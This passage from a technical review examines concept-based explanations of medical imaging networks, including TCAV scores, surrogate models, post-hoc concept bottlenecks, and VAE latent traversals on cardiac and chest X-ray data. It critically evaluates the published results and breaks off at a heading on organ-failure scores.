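The ratio in brackets is far from zero when the sensitivities are similar across images and mostly have the same sign. The researchers then divide every measure's score by the largest absolute score, so the results lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the measure raises the output on average.

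Multiplying by R² helps to screen out measures that cannot be read from the proposer's latent space. Graziani and colleagues calculated the TCAV and bidirectional scores 30 times for each measure of breast cell nuclei and tested whether the results differed from those expected of a random direction, with a significance threshold of 0.01. The Euler number, whose vector was probably random, just passed as relevant with TCAV (p = 0.01) but not with the bidirectional score (p = 1.0).

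Doubling every sensitivity doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the bidirectional score stays the same. A measure with a tiny but uniform effect can therefore outrank one with a large but variable effect, even though the score was meant to take size into account. In the invented heart network, every patient's disease score has the same sensitivity, −1.1, so the standard deviation is zero and the bidirectional score is infinite. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

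When a network chooses among more than two diagnoses, an analyst can calculate a sensitivity for each one and look for causes of error. Graziani and colleagues did this for all ten digits and found that the network was more likely to mistake a vertically stretched three for a nine, a seven or a five. The same calculation could identify the vessel measures that make a network more likely to diagnose plus disease in a normal retina.

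### When the two scores disagree

For the breast cancer network, Graziani and colleagues reported both scores for the four measures that the regression could read.

| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV score | Bidirectional score |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | +0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | +0.27 |
| Angular second moment (uniform texture) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation (similar neighbouring pixels) | 0.01 | −1.00 |

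The TCAV and bidirectional scores are consistent for texture. Higher contrast usually raises the tumour output, and more uniform or more correlated texture almost always lowers it. The scores conflict for area, because the TCAV score implies that larger nuclei would raise the output for only 34% of patches, while the positive bidirectional score implies that they would raise it on average.

A clinical measure can have a TCAV score below 0.5 and a positive bidirectional score if its few positive sensitivities are much larger than its many negative ones. Suppose three patches have sensitivities of −0.1, −0.1 and +0.4. One in three is positive, so the TCAV score is 0.33. The mean is +0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so their ratio is 0.23. Multiplying this ratio by an R² of 0.60 gives a bidirectional score of +0.14 before the final rescaling.

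Graziani and colleagues don't discuss the disagreement, but their choice of output may have contributed to it. For a network with two classes, they take the gradient of the probability. A small change in the underlying score moves a probability near 0.5 about 25 times as much as one near 0.99, so a few patches on which the network was undecided could dominate the mean.

A pathologist may want to check whether the network follows the Nottingham system, in which larger nuclei count towards a higher grade. The bidirectional score suggests that the network follows it weakly, while the TCAV score suggests that it does the opposite for most patches. A histogram of the sensitivities would be more useful than either score.

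The final rescaling can also mislead, because a bidirectional score only ranks a measure against the others that the researchers chose to include. If they had left out correlation, the score for area would have been 0.19 instead of 0.10 and the score for contrast 0.51 instead of 0.27, with no change in the network.

### Fitting a simple model to the network

Yeh and colleagues describe another limit of sensitivities. Each concept in a set may be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is missing, and the TCAV scores would not reveal the gap. An interpreter from the second family can reveal it because it has to reproduce the prediction from the listed measures alone.

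The interpreter, called a surrogate model, predicts the network's output from the concept proposer's measures, using a method a person can follow, such as a weighted sum, a short decision tree or a set of rules. A surrogate should learn from the network's outputs rather than the true diagnoses, so that it reproduces the network's mistakes too. *DiConStruct* (2024) trains its surrogate on the original network's scores and includes a graph of how the concepts influence one another, so that a user can estimate how the score would change if one concept were different. These estimates are valid only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables.

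The basic test of a surrogate is how often it gives new patients the same diagnosis as the network, which is often called fidelity. Accuracy cannot replace this measure, because two models that are each right about 90% of patients but wrong about different ones agree on only 80%. When disease is rare, overall fidelity can make a surrogate look better than it is. If the network flags 5 patients in 100, a surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with it 95% of the time, so agreement on the flagged patients should be reported separately.

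*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) counts how many of the concepts truly present on an X-ray appear among a model's top-ranked ones. Applied to a surrogate, that test would check the explanation against the X-ray rather than the network. For example, a surrogate could list every correct finding even if the network relied on a scanner mark.

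Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for testing whether a set of concepts is sufficient:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

An analyst measures the accuracy from the concepts alone by training a flexible model to convert the concept values back into an activation, which the network's later layers use to make the prediction. If the network is 90% accurate, the concepts alone give 80% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%, then completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. The score can fall to zero when one concept is missing. Suppose a network predicts disease when exactly one of two findings is present, and each finding is present in half of patients, independently of the other. Knowing only the first finding gives no better accuracy than guessing, so completeness is zero even though that finding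 is half of the rule.

If a surrogate's measures are insufficient, it can explain a different prediction from the one the network made. In the invented heart network, the points (−1, 5) and (5, −3) both give an ejection fraction of 38%, but their disease scores are 0 and 2, so the network gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88. A surrogate that uses only ejection fraction has to give both patients the same probability, which must differ from the network's for at least one of them.

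### A decision tree for chest X-rays

In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) built a surrogate for a chest X-ray network to explain its predictions of an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and fluid in the lungs (oedema). Their data came from a public collection of 473,000 X-rays and 206,000 radiologists' reports. A program searched the reports for radiographic findings and recorded whether the radiologist had described each one as present or absent, so nobody had to annotate the images with concepts.

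For each finding, a classifier was fitted to the activations of one layer with a lasso penalty. This penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and, unlike the ridge penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. The hidden units (the individual outputs of a layer) that keep a nonzero weight are the ones most closely associated with the finding. The third of the network's four blocks of layers gave the best classifiers. The units selected for a blunted costophrenic angle, which means that fluid has filled the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, all responded to the lower part of the lungs.

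These units might still have no effect on the diagnosis, so Singla and colleagues tested them with causal mediation analysis, a method for finding out how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They trained an image generator to alter each X-ray until the network changed its decision. They then ran the original X-ray through the network again but gave the units for one finding the values they had for the altered X-ray. The resulting change in the output is the finding's indirect effect:

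indirect effect = average of (output with only those units changed ÷ original output − 1)

Suppose the network's output for pleural effusion falls by 90%, from 0.80 for the original X-ray to 0.08 for the altered one. If replacing only the values of the costophrenic units lowers the output to 0.60, their indirect effect is a fall of 25%.

In the experiment, the altered images changed the output by an average of 97% for an enlarged heart, 89% for pleural effusion and 96% for oedema. Singla and colleagues ranked the findings by indirect effect, and the top ones matched those that clinicians associate with each diagnosis. Ranking by concept sensitivity, which takes much less computation, gave the same top ten in a slightly different order. Randomly chosen units had little effect, so the ranking is unlikely to have arisen by chance. But they also found that one unit can be relevant to several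 findings, so changing the units for one finding may partly change another.

In the last step, the researchers trained a shallow decision tree to reproduce the network's decisions from the outputs of the concept classifiers. They started with the highest-ranked findings and added more. The tree's recall, the share of positive cases it identifies, rose at first and then fell as less relevant findings added noise.

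Recall is a weak test of a surrogate, since a tree that called every X-ray positive would have perfect recall. Singla and colleagues describe the tree as only a partial explanation and don't report how often it agreed with the network, so a radiologist who reads its rules can't tell how many of the network's decisions they cover.

Later work applies mediation analysis during training. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) trains a network so that the concepts it activates are the ones that cause its output. This could make the explanation more trustworthy, but the method requires training a new network, so it cannot explain one that a hospital already uses.

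### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

A post-hoc concept bottleneck also predicts from concepts, but it is meant to replace the last part of the network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) take a trained network and find a concept activation vector for each concept, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. They measure how far each patient's point lies along each vector, then predict from a weighted sum of these values, fitted with a penalty that keeps many weights at or near zero. The concept images can come from a different collection, so nobody has to annotate the original training data.

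They tried this on a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, with eight concepts that dermatologists use. The largest weights towards malignancy belonged to a blue-whitish veil (a hazy patch over the lesion), an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks. Regular streaks and regular dots counted towards a benign lesion. All of this agrees with medical knowledge.

However, the weighted sum is trained to predict the true diagnoses, not the original network's outputs, so it is a new classifier built on that network's activations. Its weights describe exactly how the new classifier makes predictions from the concept values, but they may not describe the original network at all, which matters if a hospital keeps using that network.

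Replacing the network can also reduce accuracy. On images from the collection used to train the skin network, the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. This area is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On a second collection, the area fell substantially, from 0.821 to 0.736, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the replacement as matching the original.

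They can recover most of the loss by adding a residual, a second weighted sum that uses the full activation to correct the first. With it, the areas were 0.962 and 0.801. But the prediction also depends on information that no concept describes. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as preserving performance while making the model less faithful to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changes the prediction when the concepts give a wrong answer, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the list of concepts is too short.

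Their experiments with everyday photographs suggest that a residual can reduce the benefit of removing a misleading concept, though it doesn't always. In one case, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. The researchers removed the weight that linked "dog" to "table" and rescaled the others. Across ten such cases, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% without a residual, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with one. They suspect that the residual still carried information about the dog. In a second experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose which concepts to remove, and accuracy rose by about the same amount with a residual (9.4 points) as without (9.9).

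Results on medical images are less encouraging. If a bottleneck's reasons are good, a doctor who corrects a misread concept should improve the diagnosis. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested such corrections on chest X-rays and found that in post-hoc bottlenecks they helped slightly, made no difference or did harm, even with a residual. Corrections to an ordinary network's activations helped only after further training to make the network respond to them. The paper suggests that the original network may not have relied strongly on the listed findings.

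### Rules for most patients and none for the rest

One short set of rules may not suit every patient. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, fit several sets and leave some patients without any. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A selector looks at a patient's concepts and decides whether to send the patient to a rule-based model, which they call an expert.
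2. The expert learns to reproduce the network's output for the patients it receives, using logical rules over the concepts.
3. A new network, the residual, learns what the expert could not explain. It then takes the place of the original network in the next round.

The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of patients or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. The experts use only concepts that the proposer can read with a validation score of at least 0.7.

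For the skin lesion network, a single set of rules used atypical pigment networks and the blue-whitish veil for every malignant lesion. With six experts, the reasons varied. One combined the veil with regression structures (pale or scar-like areas where part of the lesion has disappeared), and another used irregular streaks, dots and globules.

Ghosh and colleagues compared their method with the original networks and with post-hoc bottlenecks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve and, in brackets, the share of patients that the experts covered.

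| Model | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, second collection | Pleural effusion on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Experts, covered patients only | 0.95 (90%) | 0.84 (94%) | 0.87 (98%) |
| Experts and final residual, all patients | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The experts perform almost as well as the original networks on skin lesions, but the comparison favours them because they leave the hardest patients to the residual. When those patients are included, the areas under the curve are 0.03 to 0.05 lower than those of the original networks. On pleural effusion, the experts score 0.04 lower, although they cover nearly all patients.

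A post-hoc bottleneck with a residual does slightly better than the full system of experts in two of the three columns, because its residual can correct every prediction. But this correction means the concepts never fully account for any patient's result. In the system of experts, a covered patient's prediction follows from the rules alone, and the system can alert the doctor when no rule applies. This alert is useful because the original network also performed poorly on uncovered patients in the experiments that checked this. However, doctors get no reasons for the predictions for uncovered patients, and these may be the cases where they need reasons most.

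All the figures in the table compare models with the true diagnoses, so they don't establish that the rules and the original network agree on each patient. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate two further tests with a network that identifies birds. With the ten most important concepts, the experts had a completeness score of 0.9, against 0.75 for a single set of rules on a post-hoc bottleneck. Setting those ten concepts to zero lowered the experts' accuracy by 53%, against 42% for the single set, which the researchers take as evidence of faithfulness. But they changed the inputs to the rules and not to the original network, so the second test only confirms that the rules depend on their own concepts.

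We can learn more about the original network from a different experiment. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to separate waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which the background usually matched the bird. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. The rules for a misclassified waterbird included "forest", which suggested that the network relied on the background. After the researchers retrained the network to suppress background information, the background was much harder to identify from its latent space. New experts fitted to the retrained network recognised about 90% of waterbirds in both settings, and their rules no longer included the background. The original rules had therefore pointed to a real fault, although the researchers had introduced it deliberately.

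Even a surrogate that agrees with the network on every patient may not give the only possible reasons. If an enlarged heart and a wide cardiac silhouette nearly always occur together, two surrogate trees that use one finding each will agree with the network about equally well. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes a method that uses this ambiguity. It offers several sets of concepts that predict well, and an expert picks the set that best matches expectations. This is reasonable for a bottleneck model, which then predicts from the chosen concepts. But an expert who picked a surrogate for a finished network this way would be choosing the most plausible explanation, and the network might be using another.

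## How can a clinician see what the network means by a measure?

An interpreter may report that a low ejection fraction raised a patient's disease score, but the researcher who fitted the concept vector chose that label. Since weakly pumping hearts are often enlarged, the vector may represent chamber size more than contraction. A cardiologist can't tell from the reported number alone. If a program could redraw the patient's heart as it would look a little further along the vector, the cardiologist could see whether the heart contracts less or is simply bigger.

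### Drawing an image from a point in latent space

A diagnostic network turns images into points but usually cannot turn points back into images, whereas an autoencoder does both. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt images resemble the originals, so the images don't need labels.

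The decoder of a plain autoencoder only learns to handle the places where training images landed. There may be gaps between them from which it produces nonsense, and a step along a concept vector can end in one. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is less prone to such gaps. For each coordinate, its encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number, and during training the decoder has to rebuild the image from a point drawn at random from that range. Neighbouring points therefore have to produce similar images. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, has two terms:

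loss = reconstruction error + β × KL divergence

The reconstruction error measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the encoder's range is from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one coordinate it is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This term is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1. It rises to 2 if the encoder moves the patient to μ = 2 and leaves σ at 1, and to 1.8 if it keeps μ at 0 but narrows σ to 0.1. The term thus pulls all patients towards the centre and keeps their ranges wide enough to overlap. A larger β gives a smoother latent space but usually blurrier images.

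Latent traversal means taking several steps along a concept vector and decoding the point reached after each one. It is best to compare the results with the decoded image at step zero rather than with the original scan, because the decoder loses some detail even without a step. In the invented heart network, one step raised the reading from 38% to 48%. With a decoder, we could turn the points before and after that step into short films of a beating heart and measure the ejection fraction in each. The vector would deserve its label if we measured about 38% and 48%, but not if the second film showed a smaller heart that pumped no better.

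### Heart scans from the UK Biobank

Clough and colleagues built a decoder into their network for coronary artery disease, so the network uses the same encoder to diagnose the disease and to draw images. They used heart scans of 10,816 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Medical records listed coronary artery disease or a heart attack for 778 of them. The training set contained 708 of these patients and 4,608 people without the disease, and the test set contained the other 70 patients and 430 people without the disease. The remaining 5,000 people's scans provided the examples for the concept vectors. The team first trained the autoencoder alone, then trained it together with the classifier by adding the classification error to the loss.

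The classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.78. The rebuilt outlines of the heart had an average Dice score of 0.93 (1 means a perfect overlap with the originals), so the decoder lost little of their shape. Besides low ejection fraction and low peak filling rate, the team tested three other signs of poor heart function.

| Concept | Test patients whose disease score it would raise | Mean sensitivity |
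|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Low peak ejection rate (the chamber empties slowly) | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low peak filling rate (it refills slowly) | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate (the upper chamber adds blood slowly) | 58.2% | 0.005 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.016 |

The researchers decoded one test patient's heart twice, once with the vector for a low peak ejection rate added and once with it subtracted. The left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, contracted noticeably differently in the two versions, as it should if the vector represents how fast the heart empties.

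One patient and one concept are weak evidence, and Clough and colleagues judged the result by eye, although they could have calculated the ejection rate from the decoded outlines as they had from the original ones. The vectors also lie in the 64-number layer, while the decoder takes 128 numbers per frame, and the team does not explain how it converted a step in one space into a step in the other.

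The decoder draws only outlines, so a cardiologist cannot see changes in the muscle's texture. The team also trained the model on the MRI images themselves, which gave an area under the curve of 0.81, but the decoded images were too blurred to be useful.

### Adding a clinical sign during training

In *Interpretable Deep Models for Cardiac Resynchronisation Therapy Response Prediction*, Puyol-Antón, Chen and colleagues (2020) included a clinical sign in the training of a similar network. Cardiac resynchronisation therapy uses a pacemaker to make the two sides of the heart contract together. About 30% of patients chosen by the usual guidelines do not respond, so the network predicts response from an MRI scan taken before treatment.

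Septal flash is a sign in which the wall between the ventricles briefly moves inward and outward as the heart starts to contract. In *Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Identifies Responders to Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy*, 88% of patients with septal flash responded to the therapy, compared with 34% of those without it. The difference was smaller among the 73 patients Puyol-Antón and colleagues studied. In that group, 27 of the 37 patients with septal flash responded (73%), compared with 20 of the 36 without it (56%).

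The network's VAE encodes each frame as 128 latent numbers. A primary classifier predicts response from all of them, and a secondary classifier predicts septal flash from the first 64. The loss includes both classifiers' errors, so training pushes information about septal flash into the first 64 numbers and leaves the rest free for factors that no cardiologist has named. Since 73 patients are too few to train an autoencoder, the team first trained it on 10,000 people from the UK Biobank. They tested the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation.

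| Network | Sensitivity (responders identified) | Specificity (non-responders identified) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and response classifier only | 96.69% | 88.23% |
| With decoder | 94.59% | 86.21% |
| With decoder and septal flash classifier | 88.43% | 84.39% |

A sample of 73 patients is too small to justify two decimal places. The full network correctly identified about 42 of the 47 responders and 22 of the 26 non-responders. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 77 to 95% for sensitivity and 66 to 94% for specificity. The septal flash classifier had a specificity of 87% and a sensitivity of 73%, so it missed about 10 of the 37 patients with the sign.

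Puyol-Antón and colleagues describe the full network as performing similarly to the version without the septal flash classifier. However, it missed about four more responders than the plain classifier. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the study was too small to rule out a real drop in performance. *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* (van de Leur, Bivona and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that predicts response to the same treatment from VAE factors of the electrocardiogram. In 161 patients from another hospital, its area under the curve was a more modest 0.67.

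Puyol-Antón and colleagues averaged the latent points of all patients the network had classified as having septal flash, then decoded the average to see what the network had learned. An experienced cardiologist saw an irregular movement of the wall, most likely septal flash. This is good evidence that the latent space represents septal flash, but not that the response classifier uses it. Both classifiers take the same numbers as input, and the response classifier could rely entirely on numbers that the septal flash classifier doesn't use. The paper doesn't report a concept sensitivity for septal flash, which would have helped to settle this.

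### Tying one dimension to one measure

Attribute regularisation goes further and reserves a single latent dimension for each measure. Take two patients, i and j, with values aᵢ and aⱼ of the measure and positions zᵢ and zⱼ on the reserved dimension. Training adds a penalty, averaged over all pairs in a batch:

penalty = | tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ) |

The sign function sgn is +1 if patient i has the higher value and −1 if patient j does. tanh squeezes the difference between the two positions into the range from −1 to 1, and δ sets how quickly it approaches the ends. Suppose patient i has the higher ejection fraction and δ = 10. If zᵢ is 0.1 larger than zⱼ, tanh gives 0.76 and the penalty is 0.24; if zᵢ is 0.1 smaller, the penalty is 1.76. Patients therefore end up in the right order along the dimension, but equal steps along it need not correspond to equal changes in ejection fraction.

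In *Attri-VAE*, Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022) applied this to MRI scans of 100 people, 67 of whom had had a heart attack. They scored how well one dimension alone predicted each measure, with 1 as the maximum. Ejection fraction scored 0.94 and wall thickness 0.95, compared with 0.03 and 0.10 for a VAE without the penalty. When they moved along the dimensions for chamber and muscle volume, the decoded hearts visibly grew.

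But a high score does not guarantee a visible change. The patient's sex scored 0.98, the highest of all, yet the decoded images looked the same along its dimension. The penalty acts on the encoder's numbers and does not force the decoder to use them. Cetin and colleagues suspect that the method has trouble with attributes that take only two values, and that sex cannot be separated from the shape of the heart. Decoded images also cannot show ejection fraction directly, because it measures the change between two moments and their scans show each heart at only one. Its dimension must therefore rely on signs that accompany weak pumping.

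*Attribute Regularized Soft Introspective Variational Autoencoder for Interpretable Cardiac Disease Classification* (2023) addresses the blurred images with a later network, AR-SIVAE. Its encoder also learns to tell real scans from generated ones, and its decoder learns to generate scans that the encoder takes for real, which makes the images sharper. The study used 150 heart scans from healthy people and patients with four kinds of heart disease. The network reserves three dimensions for the volumes of the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle. Its average interpretability score was 0.83, against 0.78 for Attri-VAE and 0.21 for a VAE without the penalty. A measure of how different the rebuilt and original scans look to people fell from 0.25 with Attri-VAE to 0.09 with AR-SIVAE.

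According to SHAP values, a classifier trained on the AR-SIVAE latent space used only the three reserved dimensions. It relied mainly on the left ventricle's volume to recognise dilated hearts and on the muscle's volume to recognise abnormally thick ones, as a cardiologist would. However, none of the autoencoders in the comparison reproduced the thickness of the muscle properly, and the decoded images changed only subtly along the muscle dimension. A doctor who wanted to see why the network had diagnosed a thickened heart would therefore have to rely on the feature that the decoded images show least accurately.

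The classifier was right for 58% of patients. A standard classifier given the three volumes directly was right for 60%, and other networks have reached 91% on the same task. The explanation is clear partly because the network uses so little of the scan.

Attribute regularisation needs a measured value for every training scan, and a hospital that wants to add a measure later has to retrain the network. But it gives each measure its own axis, which the classifier can use directly. A concept vector needs far fewer labelled scans and works on a network already in use, but related measures can share nearly the same vector, and most such networks have no decoder.

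### Large and small findings on chest X-rays

One way around the missing decoder is to train an autoencoder separately and attach it to the finished network. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, did this for chest X-ray networks. If D is the decoder, z the patient's point in the autoencoder's latent space and f the diagnostic network, they move the point to

z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

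The gradient gives the direction that raises the network's output fastest, and λ sets the size of the step. Because the direction comes from the network itself, finding it requires no labels, but it also has no clinical name.

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, replaced the gradient with a concept vector. They fitted each vector in the latent space of a plain autoencoder, using 250 X-rays with a finding and 250 without it. They then compared the pixels that changed most during the traversal with boxes marking the finding. The score, intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the results for vectors averaged over several sets of X-rays.

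| Finding | Concept vector | Latent Shift (gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The method marks as many pixels as the box contains, so a score of 0.363 means that about half of the marked pixels lay inside the box. For a partly collapsed lung, fewer than one in ten did. Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons. The autoencoder does not reproduce small details well, and small findings can appear anywhere in the lungs, while the heart is always in about the same place. Varying location is a basic problem for a single vector because it makes the same change to every patient's point, whereas the gradient differs between patients and can mark a nodule wherever it is.

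The vectors were fairly stable even where the pictures gave a doctor nothing useful to look at. For a partly collapsed lung, averaged vectors from the same collection of X-rays had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Between two collections, the similarity was 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees, while random vectors scored close to zero.

The overlap score is an imperfect guide. Cohen and colleagues found that autoencoders with more latent numbers scored higher, but the changes they produced looked unrelated to the disease.

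In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build the diagnosis on an image generator, so they don't need to attach a separate decoder. Their network, GenCBM, encodes each image as 14 layers of 512 numbers. The early layers control overall shape, and the later ones control fine texture. A linear model predicts the concepts from these numbers, and a fixed rule uses the concepts to make the diagnosis. For example, the rule classifies a skin lesion as melanoma if at least two of seven concepts are present.

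GenCBM locates a concept in an image by taking steps of many sizes along the concept's vector. For each step size, it maps the 5% of pixels that change most, then marks the pixels that appear in at least five of these maps. Small steps may change too little to see, and large steps can alter other features that usually accompany the concept, so the pixels that recur across step sizes should show the right region.

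The average F1 score for the concepts was 63% on skin lesions and 39% on chest X-rays, where a standard bottleneck model also scored 39%. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are real with the share of real findings that are reported. If both shares were 39%, about six in ten reported findings would not be real, and a sharp picture of the region could make these errors more convincing.

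Fang and colleagues write that GenCBM locates concepts more accurately than five other methods, but they support this only with example pictures. Their skin images came with annotations of where each concept appears, so they could have calculated an overlap score as Maksudov and colleagues did. It is therefore unclear whether GenCBM solves the problem of small findings.

### Checking the picture against the network

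A separately trained autoencoder learns from the scans what diseased hearts look like, so it can generate a convincing image of a weaker heart even if the diagnostic network doesn't use pumping at all. The traversals by Maksudov and colleagues don't involve a diagnostic network, so the images would be the same whichever diagnostic network a hospital used.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, show how far such a picture could mislead. They studied networks that label faces. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the training labels and in the predictions. But when the researchers altered photographs until the output for one label fell, the output for the other hardly changed, so the network was not using their connection. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" rarely went together in the labels, yet altering one changed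 the other. The team calculated

relative change = change in the second output ÷ change in the first output

As a check, they built a faulty smile detector by adding 0.3 times the output for arched eyebrows to the output for smiling. In an example photograph, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

These were faces, but the same idea gives a simple test for medical images. A researcher can measure the clinical quantity in each decoded scan and feed the scan back into the diagnostic network. If the ejection fraction changes as intended but the disease score stays the same, the scans show a change that the network does not respond to.

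In another test, Cohen and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output end. An explanation that depends on the network should quickly become unrecognisable, and theirs changed faster than three kinds of heatmap. A traversal that doesn't use the network would fail this test because it would stay the same.

A decoder can also leave out something that the network uses. Wakefield-Skórniewska and Papież (2026), in *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces*, trained networks on real photographs of the retina and tested them on the same kind of photographs after encoding and decoding. For age, R² fell from 0.62 to 0.40, even though they had not moved the points in latent space. They suspect that the network had relied partly on imaging artefacts, which the decoder removed. If so, a traversal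 would have hidden a fault that a developer needs to find.

They also generated new photographs for patients of a given age and sex. The foundation models whose latent spaces had produced these images recognised both almost perfectly. Networks trained on real photographs did much worse, identifying sex correctly in 58 to 64% of the generated images, compared with 73% of real ones. Generated images should therefore be tested on the network they are meant to explain, not only on the model that produced them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises the related concern that an external encoder misaligned with the classifier can bias the explanation.

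Newer methods give the diagnostic network more control over the altered image. *MedDiME* (2026) encodes a scan, refines its latent point in many small steps guided by the classifier's gradient, and then decodes it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds the altered image from the classifier's own causal explanation instead of using an image generator, because generators need a lot of data and are sensitive to how they are trained. Neither method labels its direction of change with a clinical measure.

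### When anatomy changes together

Even a picture that passes these tests may show several changes at once. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on 12,019 image slices of vertebrae and fitted a linear classifier for fractures in its latent space. They converted a point's distance from the classifier's boundary into a fracture grade. By reversing the conversion, they could draw the same vertebra at any grade.

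When the team moved vertebrae far enough in the healthy direction in the latent space, part of a lung appeared in the image. Fractures are uncommon in the upper spine, which lies beside the lungs, so the direction represented both "not fractured" and "higher up". In another case, the vertebra above the target collapsed while the target stayed the same. A clinician who reviewed the team's brain scans noticed that removing the swelling around a tumour also changed the size of the brain, perhaps because swelling is more common in some slices than in others.

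These oddities are useful because the classifier works in the same latent space as the decoder. If a lung appears in the picture, the classifier probably treats nearby lung as evidence of a healthy vertebra. With a separately trained autoencoder, the lung might come only from the autoencoder, and a developer would have to add and remove it to see whether the diagnostic network responds.

More training is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and height. Tall people usually have long feet, so a model trained on photographs of people may store both as a single "size". A standard VAE assumes that its latent dimensions are independent. If foot length and height each had their own dimension, the model would overestimate the probability of tall people with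 tiny feet, and so fit the real data worse. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such a model can fit correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the two properties. In experiments with 4,260 models, methods designed to separate properties failed to separate correlated ones.

Träuble and colleagues largely undid the mixing afterwards using a few labelled images, but those images showed simple objects and a robot arm rather than patients. For hearts, the labelled images would have to include unusual cases, such as enlarged hearts that pump well. Without them, the decoder cannot separate enlargement from weak pumping, so the cardiologist cannot tell which one the network associates with disease.

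## Does the approach work for patient records and physiological signals?

A hospital record is mostly a table, with a row for each hour and a column for each laboratory value, vital sign or drug. The inputs already have clinical names, so a program can explain a prediction by ranking them. But a doctor may learn very little from such a ranking. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from 70,770 inputs. They ranked the inputs by gradients and by occlusion, which removes an input and measures how much the output changes. A warming blanket came first in one list, and a vitamin pill for kidney patients came first in the other. The two lists had little in common apart from blood tests of kidney function, which show that the kidneys are failing but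 not why.

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) argues that clinicians use an account of the disease process to check a prediction, and that even a mathematically faithful ranking does not give them one.

Records are also full of gaps, because a monitor tracks the pulse continuously while a laboratory may test the blood only once a day. These gaps are informative because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. In the occlusion ranking, whether blood urea had been measured ranked above the measured value. A network's output can therefore depend on the staff's suspicions as well as the patient's condition.

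A program can shade the hours of a time series much as a heatmap highlights parts of an image. *DeepSOFA* (2018) describes a network that predicts death in intensive care and gives each hour of the stay a weight, which a chart shows as a darker or lighter bar. As with a heatmap, the shading shows a doctor where to look but not what the network found there.

Concept labels are easier to obtain for patient records than for scans. Clinicians already summarise records in scores, and a program can calculate many of these by rule.

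### Organ-failure scores as concepts

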